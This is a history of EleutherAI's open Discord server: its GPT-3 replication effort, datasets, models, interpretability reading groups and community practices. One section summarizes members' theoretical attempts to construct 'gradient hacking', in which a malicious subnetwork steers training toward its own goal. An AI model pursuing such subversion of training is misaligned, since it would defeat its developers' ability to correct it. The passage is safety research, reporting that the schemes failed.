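# EleutherAI's Discord server as an open volunteer community for interpretability research

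## Background: a public Discord server founded in 2020 to replicate GPT-3

EleutherAI is a non-profit AI research institute that works mainly through a public server on the chat service Discord. According to its website, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened the server in July 2020 for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had described but not released. Anyone could join. Volunteers did the work without pay from EleutherAI, and some had never worked in machine learning before. From 2021 the server also hosted interpretability research, which tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal states and weights.

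### What a language model is, and what is inside one

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word, punctuation or sometimes a run of spaces. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To produce text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again, a process called autoregressive generation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that start out random. Training repeatedly runs the model on real text and slightly adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

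Almost every model in this history is a transformer, a design in which the text passes through a stack of similar layers. GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model that Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, released from the server, will do as an example. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. For each token in the input the model starts with a vector of 6,144 numbers, and these vectors then go through 44 layers. Every layer has an attention step, in which each token's vector draws on the vectors of the tokens before it, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each vector separately. Many transformers run the two steps one after the other. Black and colleagues ran them side by side to save time and added up the results, so that (leaving out some rescaling)

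$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \mathrm{Attention}(h_l) + \mathrm{FeedForward}(h_l).$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state, the vector that the transformer holds for a token after layer $l$. Each layer updates the hidden state by adding to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix $W$, which has one row per vocabulary token, to get 50,257 scores. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one: $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_{44})$.

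GPT-NeoX-20B therefore computes roughly 550 million hidden-state numbers (44 × 2,048 × 6,144) when it processes a text of 2,048 tokens, the longest it can take at once. Interpretability researchers want to know what those numbers represent and how the weights transform them. One technique, the logit lens, reads the hidden state of a middle layer as if it were already a next-token prediction. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a model's algorithms, is motivated partly by safety. Black and colleagues wanted people to be able to detect a deceptive algorithm inside a model before it caused a real-world failure.

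Someone who can only use a model through a company's API can do none of this. The API accepts text and returns text, perhaps with a few probabilities, while the hidden states stay on the company's machines. A researcher who has the weights can recompute every hidden state, change one halfway through the computation to see whether the prediction changes, or train the model further. Black and colleagues conceded that some safety research needs only an API, but wrote that interpretability "relies heavily on the ability to inspect and modify weights and activations". Activations are the numbers a network computes as it runs, including its hidden states. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and inspect. In mid-2020, no open-weight model was anywhere near the size of GPT-3.

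### How a Discord server works

A Discord server is an online community space, not a computer that runs models. It is divided into channels, which are standing chat rooms for one subject each, and members can open threads within a channel for smaller conversations. People can take part under a pseudonym, and newcomers can usually read months of old messages. Discord is popular among gamers, and Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, thought that its unserious reputation helped because researchers who felt they were chatting were more willing to share half-supported guesses and negative results.

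Some channels on EleutherAI's server were for general talk, from casual to technical, and others were for coordinating particular projects. By convention, every member could read nearly all of them. The models ran elsewhere, on donated hardware, but one channel, #the-faraday-cage, began as a place where any member could try out the group's early models, "mostly to laugh at how terrible they were", according to EleutherAI's (2021) retrospective on the server's first year.

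### From a joke to a server

At the end of May 2020, OpenAI published its description of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that could write passable pastiche and complete simple code. OpenAI did not release the weights or training data. It sold access through an API and later gave Microsoft an exclusive licence. EleutherAI followed, and Leahy described its beginnings as "something of a joke" in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*.

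Leahy made the joke on another Discord server, Shawn Presser's TPU Podcast, where people discussed machine learning. He had already tried to replicate GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, and still had free use of many TPUs, Google's chips for training neural networks, through a Google research programme. He had just seen a paper that made training still larger models look almost feasible, and he suggested that somebody should replicate GPT-3. Another member answered "this but unironically". By EleutherAI's account, the founders did not expect to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had nothing better to do. Once they had filled Presser's text-AI channels with their plans, they opened their own server, LibreAI. Within weeks they renamed it EleutherAI, from the Greek for liberty. A member called goolulusaurs had proposed the name, and Leahy announced it after a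 vote in which, he said, not many people had taken part.

Hardware was the obstacle from the start. The group worked out that training a model of GPT-3's size would take more than two years even with Google's generous allowance of TPUs, and the software for using them was very hard to use. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that had moved into cloud computing, then offered its GPUs, the graphics processors on which most AI training runs, in exchange for a GPT-3-like model that its customers could use. Neither side paid the other. The group announced the arrangement in the first days of 2021 and began a new codebase, GPT-NeoX, for the new hardware, but a worldwide GPU shortage soon delayed the work.

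### The Pile and three sets of models

The volunteers' first big result was a dataset. OpenAI had not released the text it used to train GPT-3, and after looking at the quality of ordinary web scrapes, the volunteers decided to assemble their own. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2020), submitted on 31 December, describes a collection of 22 sources totaling 825 GiB. Filtered web pages made up the largest share, and the rest included biomedical articles, books, computer code, court opinions, patents, film subtitles and old chat logs. Better sources were given more weight, so one pass through the Pile includes three passes through Wikipedia. In tests, models the size of GPT-2 performed better when trained on the Pile than on either of two web-scrape datasets.

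The Pile removed the first obstacle outsiders faced in training a large model, a lack of training data. It also let anyone studying a Pile-trained model check what text the model had been trained on, which no outsider could do for GPT-3. However, the collection was legally vulnerable because one of its largest parts, Books3, was 101 GiB of books that Presser had made available from a private file-sharing tracker without their authors' consent.

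GPT-Neo came next, with models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The volunteers had trained both as practice for something bigger, then left them on a hard drive for months because they did not think anyone would care about models so small. They released the weights on 21 March 2021, with a notebook that let people run the models or fine-tune them (train them further) on their own data. By July the models had passed 100,000 downloads.

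In June 2021, EleutherAI released a larger model, GPT-J-6B, with 6 billion parameters. According to VentureBeat's *EleutherAI claims new NLP model approaches GPT-3-level performance*, Ben Wang led the work, using a new, simpler codebase he had written for the spare TPUs. Training took about five weeks, InfoQ (2021) reported, and the model performed close to the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on common benchmarks. Students could now study the inner workings of a GPT-3-like model of that size, and people without hardware could try it through a web demo.

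GPT-NeoX-20B, released in February 2022, was the closest the group came to its original goal of replicating GPT-3. It has about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. Black and colleagues found it no better on ordinary language tasks than a 13-billion-parameter model that Facebook's researchers had recently released, though it did well on science and mathematics. Training took 96 high-end GPUs and 1,830 hours, or about eleven weeks, which a university student could not have managed alone. Along with the finished weights, the group promised checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's parameters, from every thousandth of its 150,000 training steps. Researchers can use these to study when during training some piece of internal machinery appears, which they can't learn from the finished model alone.

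Stella Biderman, a mathematician who helped lead several of these projects, later told the US Senate that three of EleutherAI's models had each been the largest open-source language model in the world when they came out. Phang and colleagues limited the claim to English models of GPT's general type. They also left out an 11-billion-parameter model that was already public because, they said, it did worse than much smaller ones. With those qualifications, the claim seems fair. By early 2022, Black and colleagues could cite work by outside researchers who had used the earlier models, including a study that traced where a GPT model stores facts and then edited them.

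### Who came, and what they did first

EleutherAI advertised its server in its *About Us* as open to "contributors of all backgrounds". Most early members came from outside academic machine learning. Phang and colleagues recalled software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. In the July 2021 retrospective, ten early members describe how they got involved, and several mention the work that drew them in.

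Laurence Golding, a web developer, was bored, followed a link from Reddit, and "then proceeded to spend the next month doing data scraping and processing". His part of the Pile was OpenWebText2, a set of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Building it meant collecting every link submitted to Reddit up to April 2020, discarding those with a combined score below 3, downloading the pages, extracting their text and removing near-duplicates. About 17 million documents remained. The work was laborious, but a web developer already knows how to do most of it without knowing how to train a neural network.

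The Pile consisted of 22 separate sources, so one person could take the patents or the Hacker News threads, write a script, and hand over a file without understanding everybody else's part. Charles Foster, who had started as a "lurker" (someone who reads but does not post), took the patents.

Janko Prester, a front-end engineer, expected the server to be only a pleasant place to talk about AI. He began contributing by writing JavaScript, the language of web pages, which he wrote that machine learning engineers despise "while still needing it". The group needed someone to build its demos and websites, and few other members wanted to.

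Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, also began by only reading, which he thought could not hurt. Five months later he had helped with the early development of GPT-NeoX, worked on papers and maintained the website. He became one of three lead authors on the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, and Black and colleagues credited him with work on the training infrastructure, the way the model encodes word order, and the estimate of its carbon emissions. They also credited Golding with work on evaluation.

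Jason Phang was already a PhD student at New York University, and he valued the server's informal company as a replacement for water cooler conversations in a year when people couldn't have them in person. For the Pile, he measured how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predicted each kind of text in it. Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer, was annoyed that OpenAI had not given him access to GPT-3 when he heard of the project on another Discord server. At first he only watched. He later found his first stable job, largely through friends he had made at EleutherAI.

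These cheerful stories call for some caution, because all ten come from people who stayed and who wrote them for a birthday post. They leave out anyone who joined, could not follow the chatter and left after a week. Horace He, another of the ten, wrote that many people offered to help but that those who stuck around had nothing in common except an interest in pushing AI research forward. They probably also had free time, since a month of unpaid scraping required a month of free evenings, and an unusual number of people had those in the summer of 2020.

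The entry tasks were scraping, web development, training code, and benchmarks. Someone could describe each in a few messages and see fairly quickly whether the result worked. None of the ten described getting in through interpretability.

### Why open models, if AI is dangerous?

The founders believed that future AI systems might be catastrophically dangerous, yet they were giving away the most powerful models they could build. Leahy explained the reasoning in EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*.

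The central argument was that some safety research requires access to large pretrained models, because some abilities appear only at larger sizes and because interpretability researchers need the model itself. Leahy took very seriously the possibility that the first truly transformative AI would be a scaled-up transformer, in which case researchers ought to study transformers while they were still harmless. GPT-3 had been around for some time without causing a disaster, so models of that size were evidently safe enough to release. But Leahy said the group would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters if it somehow had one, since no one could know what such a system might do.

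Leahy then argued that withholding a GPT-3-like model protects no one. He estimated that more than 99% of the damage was done when OpenAI published its paper and showed that simply scaling up works. After that, any well-funded actor could build such a model, and several had. He expected a tiny minority of the worst actors to do nearly all the harm, and to get the technology regardless. On the risk of mass machine-written propaganda, he argued that troll farms were already cheap and that society needed defences that did not depend on keeping the tools scarce.

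The two arguments are slightly in tension, because if GPT-3 is easy to copy, safety researchers shouldn't need EleutherAI to copy it for them. Both arguments can hold only if copying it is easy for a company or a state but out of reach for a graduate student, which is plausible given what GPT-NeoX-20B took to train. But then a release also helps bad actors who are as poor as the graduate student, so the case depends on the claim that such people do little of the total damage. Leahy gave no data for that claim, and the 99% figures are guesses.

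Open models may also speed up AI development and so leave less time for safety work. Black and colleagues accepted that this risk was real but judged it small for their own model, because the companies pushing AI development hardest already had better ones. They warned that the argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". It therefore applies only to models big enough to be worth studying and far enough behind the frontier that releasing them changes little.

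Jack Clark (2021), writing in his AI research newsletter *Import AI 253*, did not agree with all of the arguments the group had made publicly for its position, but he was glad to be able to read them. He was more puzzled by Google, which was supplying some of the computing power for these replications and had given no explanation.

EleutherAI's safety work had barely begun by July 2021. Its retrospective that month named one contribution to the wider field of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. This was *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* (leogao, 2021), an essay Leo Gao had posted under his username on 2 June. Gao asked what would follow if language models kept improving with size until they had captured the processes that produce human text, including human thought. One idea was to find such a model's representation of human values,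 perhaps using interpretability tools to locate it in the network, and use it to steer another system. He gave this about a 10% chance of working. The essay contained no experiments, and he labelled it as mostly intuition. The retrospective also reported that several groups on the server were expanding their work on safety, but in October 2022 Phang and colleagues still described EleutherAI's interpretability research as unpublished.

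## July 2021 to July 2022: an interpretability reading group, and the founders leave

In its first year the server had one main channel for AI safety, #alignment, where members talked while they worked on other things. EleutherAI recalled in May 2023 that as the core members took the subject more seriously, the channel turned into "a whole host of channels about different facets of alignment". In October 2022, Phang and colleagues described a section of the server for technical alignment discussion, commentary on new publications and reading groups for beginners.

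Interpretability became a regular subject on the server. EleutherAI's second retrospective, which begins in July 2021, noted a marked rise in talk about safety and interpretability in early 2022. It included an example from Curtis Huebner, who posted as AI_WAIFU and later helped run the organization. Huebner was worried about agents whose utility has no upper limit, because their expected utility can then be undefined. Using the number of catgirls as the example of utility, Huebner proposed rescaling utility separately for each possible universe, so that the worst available policy scored 0 and the best scored 1, but had not proved that the scheme worked. Other members won prizes or honorable mentions in a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its training rewards a more pleasing answer.

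### The reading groups

EleutherAI thought the reading groups were probably the most notable success of this period, and singled out the one on interpretability. That group's members looked for new papers on the inner workings of neural networks and invited the authors to present them. EleutherAI did not name the organizer or the guests, or describe a formal way of choosing papers. The later *Mechanistic Interpretability Reading Group*, on a different Discord server, chose papers more systematically, by shortlisting four or five each week and putting them to a vote.

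One session is publicly documented. A list of videos related to a Stanford lecture includes a recording, an hour and three quarters long, of the EleutherAI group discussing in-context learning and induction heads. The number 220423 in its title is presumably the date, 23 April 2022. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) came out on 8 March, so the group would have discussed it less than seven weeks later.

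In-context learning is a language model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, traced much of it to a particular kind of attention head. A head is one of several units that run in parallel within an attention step, each with its own weights for choosing which earlier tokens to draw on. If the text has contained token A followed by token B, and A now appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B:

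$$[A]\,[B]\ \ldots\ [A] \rightarrow [B].$$

An induction head lets a model that has read an invented surname once complete it the next time the first name appears. The simplest version takes two layers. A head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each token's hidden state. The induction head, in the second layer, finds an earlier token whose predecessor matches the current token and copies that earlier token into the prediction.

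Olsson and colleagues examined models at many points in training and found that induction heads formed during a short early window, when in-context learning also improved sharply. Removing the heads from small models weakened this ability, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Studying similar questions in a big open model required its checkpoints, but when EleutherAI wrote its second retrospective, it had received no serious requests for those of GPT-NeoX-20B.

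A campus group could take up a new paper just as quickly. Quintin Pope, an EleutherAI member, also organized an alignment reading group at Oregon State University, and on the day the induction-heads paper came out, Pope (2022) announced that the group would discuss it that Friday. That group was also open to anyone interested. But the server could also give people somewhere to keep talking after a meeting, in channels where researchers and beginners were already active. One member, who signed as Gabriel Syme and called himself a novice, valued being able to talk directly to AI experts there.

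For newer members, EleutherAI also hosted a modified version of an alignment curriculum by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which introduced the field through readings and discussions. This gave beginners a starting point and people to ask for help. In the server's first year, newcomers had mostly started contributing by scraping data or writing code, but the reading group required neither. Attending didn't necessarily lead to research, and EleutherAI gave no figures for how many people attended or went on to a project.

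Members could start their own groups. On 28 May 2022, Ulisse Mini invited readers of the forum LessWrong to a thread on the server where people were working through a textbook on functional analysis, the mathematics of infinite-dimensional spaces (*Functional Analysis Reading Group*, Mini 2022). They covered about two sections a week, which took Mini around five hours. Mini thought a motivated latecomer could still catch up.

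### How a discussion became a public post

Most of this talk stayed on Discord, where an outsider would have to join and search for it, but members sometimes wrote it up. By the end of September 2021, Leo Gao had turned one long discussion into *Obstacles to gradient hacking*, a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for safety researchers.

Gradient descent is the part of training that calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the model's error. Gradient hacking is a hypothetical failure in which part of a model influences this process so that training serves that part's goal. Server members had started discussing it because of an earlier forum post, and they tried to build an example by hand.

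They imagined a model with an honest subnetwork, which does the task the trainers set, and a malicious subnetwork $m$, which has another task. Two functions, $f$ and $g$, turn each training example $x$ into a question and an answer for $m$, whose error is

$$L_m\big(m(f(x)),\, g(x)\big).$$

Suppose the trainers want the model to sort scientific papers by subject. Then $f$ could pick out the body of a paper and $g$ its abstract, so that $m$ would learn to summarize. An enforcement mechanism spoils the honest subnetwork's output whenever $m$ does badly, so gradient descent that only targets sorting errors would also tend to make $m$ better at summarizing.

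However, gradient descent can more easily weaken the enforcement mechanism, or change $g$ until the answer is always the same and $m$ has nothing to learn. The members therefore had to protect both parts from change while still letting the gradient pass through the enforcement mechanism to $m$. Multiplying a part's output by zero protects it completely, but also stops it from affecting anything. A staircase function has a slope of zero on each step and still passes information forward, but Gao doubted that a network would easily learn one or keep it stable. Other ideas depended on features of a particular architecture or on rounding errors. The group found neither a working example nor a proof that none could exist.

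After Gao posted the summary, a reader suggested protecting a piece of the network by keeping two copies, so that changing either one alone would make no difference. The answer was a short proof. Let $C(a,b)$ combine the outputs of the copies. For the protection to work, both partial derivatives of $C$ must be zero whenever $a=b$. Now define $k(t)=C(t,t)$. By the chain rule,

$$k'(t)=\frac{\partial C}{\partial a}+\frac{\partial C}{\partial b}=0,$$

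so $k$ is constant, and two copies that agree have no influence on the model whatever they agree on. The reader pointed out that $C$ might still depend on copies that disagree. The reply accepted that the claim covered only the case where they agree, but held that this was enough to defeat the scheme.

Gao thanked Evan Hubinger, the safety researcher who had introduced the term gradient hacking; Charles Foster, the former lurker who had prepared the Pile's patents; and alstroemeria313, better known on the server for generating images. These acknowledgments suggest who had been in the conversation. An open channel had let these people work on the same problem, but it still took Gao to turn their discussion into something outsiders could cite.

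By the end of January 2022, five more forum posts had linked to the summary. In one of them, *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, Gao concluded that the usual framing of the problem, including his own, was confused. EleutherAI lists both of Gao's posts among its research papers, but they are theoretical and did not require looking inside a trained model. Nobody managed to build the example by hand, either. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), from Conjecture, a company Leahy and Black had founded by then, grew out of further failed attempts. Its author admitted that the failures might only reflect a lack of creativity.

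### The "identity crisis"

The growing interest in alignment also led the founders to leave the server. By May 2023 all of them had gone to do alignment research full time, Leahy and Black at Conjecture and Gao at OpenAI. EleutherAI placed its "identity crisis" between April and July 2022, when the remaining members sometimes wondered whether the organization was over.

Ben Wang, who had led the work on GPT-J-6B, left to research language models at OpenAI. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of the members with experience in text-to-image models, and that research gradually moved off the server. Louis Castricato's work had outgrown a single Discord channel, and he set up CarperAI to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Phang and colleagues still called CarperAI a lab within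 EleutherAI that October, but in early 2023 EleutherAI published a shorter version of the second retrospective that listed it among three groups that had left to form their own organizations.

Some of these people stayed involved. Gao kept contributing to the server's alignment discussions, and Katherine Crowson, one of the text-to-image researchers, kept collaborating with people there. Stella Biderman spent much of mid-2022 on BigScience, a large open collaboration on language models, where she met Hailey Schoelkopf and Colin Raffel. Both later became prominent contributors to EleutherAI's projects.

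In the short run, though, each departure encouraged others, in what EleutherAI called a "vicious cycle." People wanted to be where the activity was, so they went to work on projects elsewhere, which left less research on the server and gave everyone else less reason to stay. A company that loses an engineer can use the salary to hire another, but EleutherAI had been attracting volunteers with the chance to work beside people doing interesting research, so each departure left it with less to offer new ones.

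EleutherAI as an organization led very little research in these months. The main exception was a paper on VQGAN-CLIP, a text-to-image method that members had developed in spring 2021 and wrote up about a year later. People still used the server to learn, as in Mini's functional analysis group, but they had mostly stopped organizing research there.

### Conjecture's case for paying people

Conjecture (2022) introduced itself on 8 April in *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*. Leahy and Black had founded the company in London with Gabriel Alfour, and most of its early staff came from EleutherAI. Paid staff outside EleutherAI were now doing some of the work that the server's discussions had encouraged. Much of Conjecture's first research was in mechanistic interpretability, including polysemanticity, the tendency of one neuron to respond to several unrelated things.

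In the comments, Leahy wrote that he and Black would still help moderate EleutherAI and choose its projects, though they would have less time for it, and that the group's progress did not seem to be slowing. EleutherAI later said the slump began that month.

Leahy mainly complained that unpaid people on the server would not reliably do boring work. The second retrospective compared running the server to herding very clever cats with severe ADHD, and gave this as the reason the founders wanted a more structured organization for the big problems. They also wanted to grow quickly. *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022) invited questions the next day, and Leahy explained that the company had sought roughly eight figures in investment, more than the charitable funders of alignment research usually gave to an unproven team. Venture capitalists had offered that much with fewer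 conditions.

The history of GPT-NeoX-20B partly supports the complaint. The volunteers wanted to archive every checkpoint but started training before they had enough storage. They decided to move old checkpoints by hand, forgot more than once, and had to repair the run after it crashed. Later, a bug in the code that merged the pieces of the finished model hurt the model's performance, and their announcement wrongly reported that it had scored lower than a smaller model on standard tests.

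But they did finish it. When Black announced the model, he mentioned a year of shipping delays and "aggressively boring debugging", which people had done in their spare time. Volunteers had also spent months cleaning data for the Pile. Unpaid people would evidently do dull work for a goal they cared about, at least for a while and with plenty of free time. It is less clear that they would do it for interpretability, whose goal was harder to picture than an open copy of GPT-3. They had produced some useful interpretability software. A notice for the Oregon State *AI Alignment Reading Group* pointed members to EleutherAI's public code for knowledge neurons, a method for locating and altering facts stored in a transformer. In early 2022 three members also began work on the tuned lens, a way of reading a model's intermediate predictions, but they got busy and the project stalled.

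This is hard to settle from EleutherAI's own figures. The group credited its members with 28 papers, dozens of models and 10 codebases over about 18 months, but that period extended past the slump, and the total included papers led by other groups, one of which EleutherAI had mainly supported with computing power and advice.

Leahy also left because of a problem that money could not have fixed on an open server. He thought alignment research would almost certainly turn up ideas that also made AI more powerful, and that a public community had trouble keeping such ideas to itself. Conjecture therefore kept its work private by default, nearly the opposite of the server's practice, and reviewed each piece before publishing it. Leahy insisted that EleutherAI had never favored publishing everything either, which was consistent with his earlier case for releasing its models.

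Biderman agreed that the server was too chaotic, but she thought people left because EleutherAI taught them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asked them to keep working for free. That explains the spring 2022 departures better than a dislike of boring tasks does, because Black, Wang and Gao had already done much of the unglamorous work before they left. Biderman had offers from language-model companies herself, but spent the summer planning how to bring research back to the server.

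## August to December 2022: the rules of open membership and the plan to revive the server

By August 2022 Biderman had a plan for bringing research back to the server. It relied on letting strangers watch the research as it happened, as EleutherAI had always done. In October she and four other members described this practice in a paper and argued that outsiders should be able to see and join the research at every stage, not just receive the models and code at the end. Phang and colleagues presented the paper as a poster that year in a workshop on research collaboration at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

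### Who counted as a member

Anyone could join the Discord server, and EleutherAI had no other form of membership. According to Phang and colleagues, people were members if they considered themselves members. Doctoral students and newcomers could open the same channels, apart from a few private ones for administration and moderation. The group held research discussions in channels every server member could read, unless there was a reason for privacy, and called this convention "public by default".

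Almost all of this discussion was in writing, except for the reading groups, some alignment discussions and a casual weekly voice chat. Text suited a group spread over many time zones because people could answer a question hours later. It also left a record that newcomers could use to search for old arguments, find out why a project had chosen one method over another, and read about failed attempts that papers usually leave out.

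Phang and colleagues compared the server to a laboratory where anyone could wander the halls and listen to people work. The server had only a few general channels, so several conversations often overlapped. Phang and colleagues conceded that this could be chaotic, but thought that overhearing each other also gave members more chances to work together.

Work done in public could still go unnoticed. When GPT-NeoX-20B began training in 2021, the team left its live training charts open to anyone without announcing anything, because they were curious who would notice. As far as EleutherAI could tell, the first person to notice was an anonymous user of the message board 4chan, whom everyone else ignored. Other 4chan users rediscovered the charts more than a week later, on 18 November, and people started asking about the model.

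The open membership rule has changed little since 2022. EleutherAI still does not distinguish strongly on the server between employees, volunteers and collaborators from other institutions, though it now describes the community as one that caters to researchers.

### BigScience, LAION and ML Collective

EleutherAI was the only major AI lab Phang and colleagues knew of that worked mainly in public. They compared it with three other open groups, including BigScience, a collaboration where Biderman had spent much of mid-2022. More than 1,000 volunteers worked there between May 2021 and July 2022 to build BLOOM, a multilingual language model. They coordinated in a Slack workspace that Phang's group called invite-only and closed to non-participants.

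BigScience was easier to enter than that suggests. Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023) interviewed leaders of three volunteer AI projects for *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* and reported that all three, including BigScience, were open to any interested participant. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with developers from 14 open language model projects, reports that BigScience's organizers first sent 200 to 300 targeted invitations and then issued open ones, which attracted about a thousand people. Outsiders could therefore join BigScience, but they had to sign up before reading its conversations. On EleutherAI's server, people could look around before deciding whether to take part, as Eric Hallahan had. People also lurked in BigScience after signing up, and the leaders Ding and colleagues interviewed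 saw nothing wrong with it.

BigScience also actively recruited people. One organizer told Linåker and colleagues about writing customized invitations to researchers outside the organizers' own networks, for instance by asking who in South America might be interested. EleutherAI seems mostly to have waited for people to find it, and several early members had done so through Reddit or other Discord servers. Without invitations, an open community probably draws mainly people who already spend time in related online spaces, and can miss those who would never have thought of joining.

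BigScience's larger size had other drawbacks. Hugging Face, the company that coordinated the project, had between 12 and 45 employees working on it full time, and the company's chief scientific officer made the final decisions. Even so, an EleutherAI developer complained to Linåker and colleagues that BigScience had been "done by committee", which took a lot of time and produced compromise more often than agreement.

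LAION, known for its open datasets of captioned images, had a public Discord server like EleutherAI's, but according to Phang and colleagues, its members made heavy use of private threads and did much of their research on a second, private server until it was ready to show. ML Collective focused on training researchers and connecting them with one another more than on running its own lab. These descriptions come from EleutherAI members who were arguing that their group was unusual. They stated BigScience's rule about Slack but left out how easily people could get in.

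### From a new paper to a finished project

Nobody at EleutherAI assigned projects. Phang and colleagues described how most projects developed, but not who dropped out. One can only infer that, with some help from accounts of similar groups.

A project usually began when a member read a new paper, heard about a new finding or became curious about something an existing project had left open. Members didn't need permission to start, but they did need to read technical English quickly, since the papers and the chat were in English, and to know enough to tell an open question from one answered years ago. People who couldn't follow several overlapping conversations probably went quiet at this stage. The reading groups could help them catch up, but somebody with weak English may never have reached the point of having an idea.

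The member then often ran the first experiments alone, which was probably the hardest step for a beginner. Shared hardware came later, so the member had to get the first results on their own computer or in a free online notebook. That was enough for the smaller GPT-Neo model, whose 1.3 billion parameters take up about 2.6 GB at two bytes each, but GPT-NeoX-20B takes up about 40 GB, more than any consumer graphics card held in 2022. The member also had to write the code, perhaps after a day's work, without knowing whether anyone would care. An observer of Discord research groups later wrote, in the forum post *on open science research labs on discord and getting more*, that a bare idea usually attracts little interest, especially from a newcomer, and advised people to show code, papers or a strong write-up. Someone with a good question but no way to test it could therefore drop out unnoticed.

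Once the results looked promising, the member asked for volunteers. This took more nerve than skill, because everyone on the server could see the request. An EleutherAI developer told Linåker and colleagues that developers from companies that kept their own work closed regularly joined the conversations. Their presence made the server a good place to ask for help, but it could also discourage a shy beginner from asking. An encouraging reply from a well-known member would have helped a lot, because it would have signaled to everyone else that the idea deserved attention.

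A newcomer could also start by answering somebody else's request. On *Get Involved*, a web page from when GPT-NeoX was under development, EleutherAI described skilled deep learning engineers as its biggest need. It told readers to study the code, choose a problem from the public list and message Sid Black with questions. An experienced programmer could act on that right away, but a beginner would have needed someone to work with them. Ding and colleagues found that new contributors to The Turing Way, a data science handbook that volunteers write together, often had to pair with established ones for their first contribution. Phang's group mentioned no such pairing at EleutherAI.

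When a project had a clear scope, its members could request a share of EleutherAI's GPUs. Phang and colleagues didn't explain who approved these requests or on what grounds. Presumably applicants had to say which experiments they wanted to run and roughly how much computing time they needed, which is hard to estimate for anyone who has never used a cluster. The membership rule let people read every channel but didn't give them access to the hardware. A newcomer with no established collaborator to vouch for them was probably at a disadvantage.

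The project might also get its own channel, where its members worked and other people followed their progress, sometimes fixing a bug or sharing what they knew. This was probably the easiest place for a newcomer to begin, since somebody else had already chosen the question and a useful contribution could be as small as explaining an error message. It still took regular attention, because someone who could only check in once a week would often find that the others had solved the problem or changed the plan.

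The last step was writing up the results. EleutherAI announced completed projects to the whole server if its members had played a significant part in them. Writing a paper takes persistence and familiarity with academic conventions, which self-taught members may not have had. According to the later forum post, most projects on such servers die, and a paper usually needs at least one fairly skilled person to lead it. Sometimes a member took the lead because nobody else was free. A developer told Linåker and colleagues that when members suggested a project the core team had no time for, the team would answer, "Would you like to be in charge of it?"

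### Novices who became core contributors

Phang and colleagues reported that people who knew very little computer science and nothing about research had become core contributors, or had even led projects, "within a matter of weeks". They described this evidence as anecdotal and gave no names or numbers. All five of them belonged to the group they were praising. Several people may well have progressed this quickly, but the paper gives no count of others who tried and gave up.

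Some of the testimonies in EleutherAI's second retrospective fit the claim. A member called Orz joined while looking for an open version of Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant. Orz's previous experience was with TF-IDF, a decades-old method of scoring words by how often they occur. Orz had to learn nearly everything after joining, but went on to take part in current research with guidance from others on the server. Wes Brown was also new to large language models, but he had years of experience in high-performance computing and helped with the network hardware used to train GPT-NeoX-20B.

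The subject probably mattered as well. Someone who changed a line in the server's text-to-image notebook could see from the picture whether the change had helped, and many people made their own versions of the notebook. Researchers can rarely judge interpretability work so quickly. In October 2022 the group's interpretability research was still unpublished, so the novices who succeeded within weeks had presumably worked mostly in other areas.

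The closest figure for the share of members who are active comes from SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation that organizes its language-model volunteers in a similar way. Linåker and colleagues reported that it had over 3,500 passive members on Discord and 100 active ones, fewer than 3% of the total. EleutherAI's proportion may have been different, but Phang and colleagues wrote that many of its members never joined a project either. They were quite happy with this because these people still answered questions and made suggestions in the channels.

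### Fading volunteers and borrowed ideas

Phang and colleagues wrote frankly about the problems of running an open server with unpaid volunteers. People who were enthusiastic at first did less over time, or delivered their part late or not at all, which held up everyone else. They wrote that EleutherAI had been fortunate in its members and had projects famous enough to attract more, but this was hardly a remedy, and they admitted that the group needed better ways to reward good work. People running a study of the hidden states in a small model could not count on fame to replace those who left. One member of Masakhane, a volunteer group working on African languages, told Linåker and colleagues that the group eventually decided to hire a community manager because the volunteers doing that job moved on when their lives or jobs changed.

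Anyone who could read a project's channel could take its ideas, and a company or a rich university group could finish the experiments first. EleutherAI tried to keep the record accurate by blogging about findings it did not write up formally and by citing its own tweets, such as a 2021 tweet by Biderman about rotary embeddings, a way of encoding word order. Phang and colleagues acknowledged that this did not always work, but judged the loss acceptable given how much the group gained from working in public.

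The risk of losing a paper was surely more acceptable to a researcher who already had ten than to someone who hoped a first paper would lead to a job or a doctoral place. The open server was supposed to be especially good for such newcomers.

### Whether alignment research should be public

Some information, such as a trick that makes AI systems more powerful, may do harm once it is public. EleutherAI considered this risk before releasing a large model, but nobody could review every message in an open chat as carefully. Phang and colleagues said the group relied on its members to share information responsibly.

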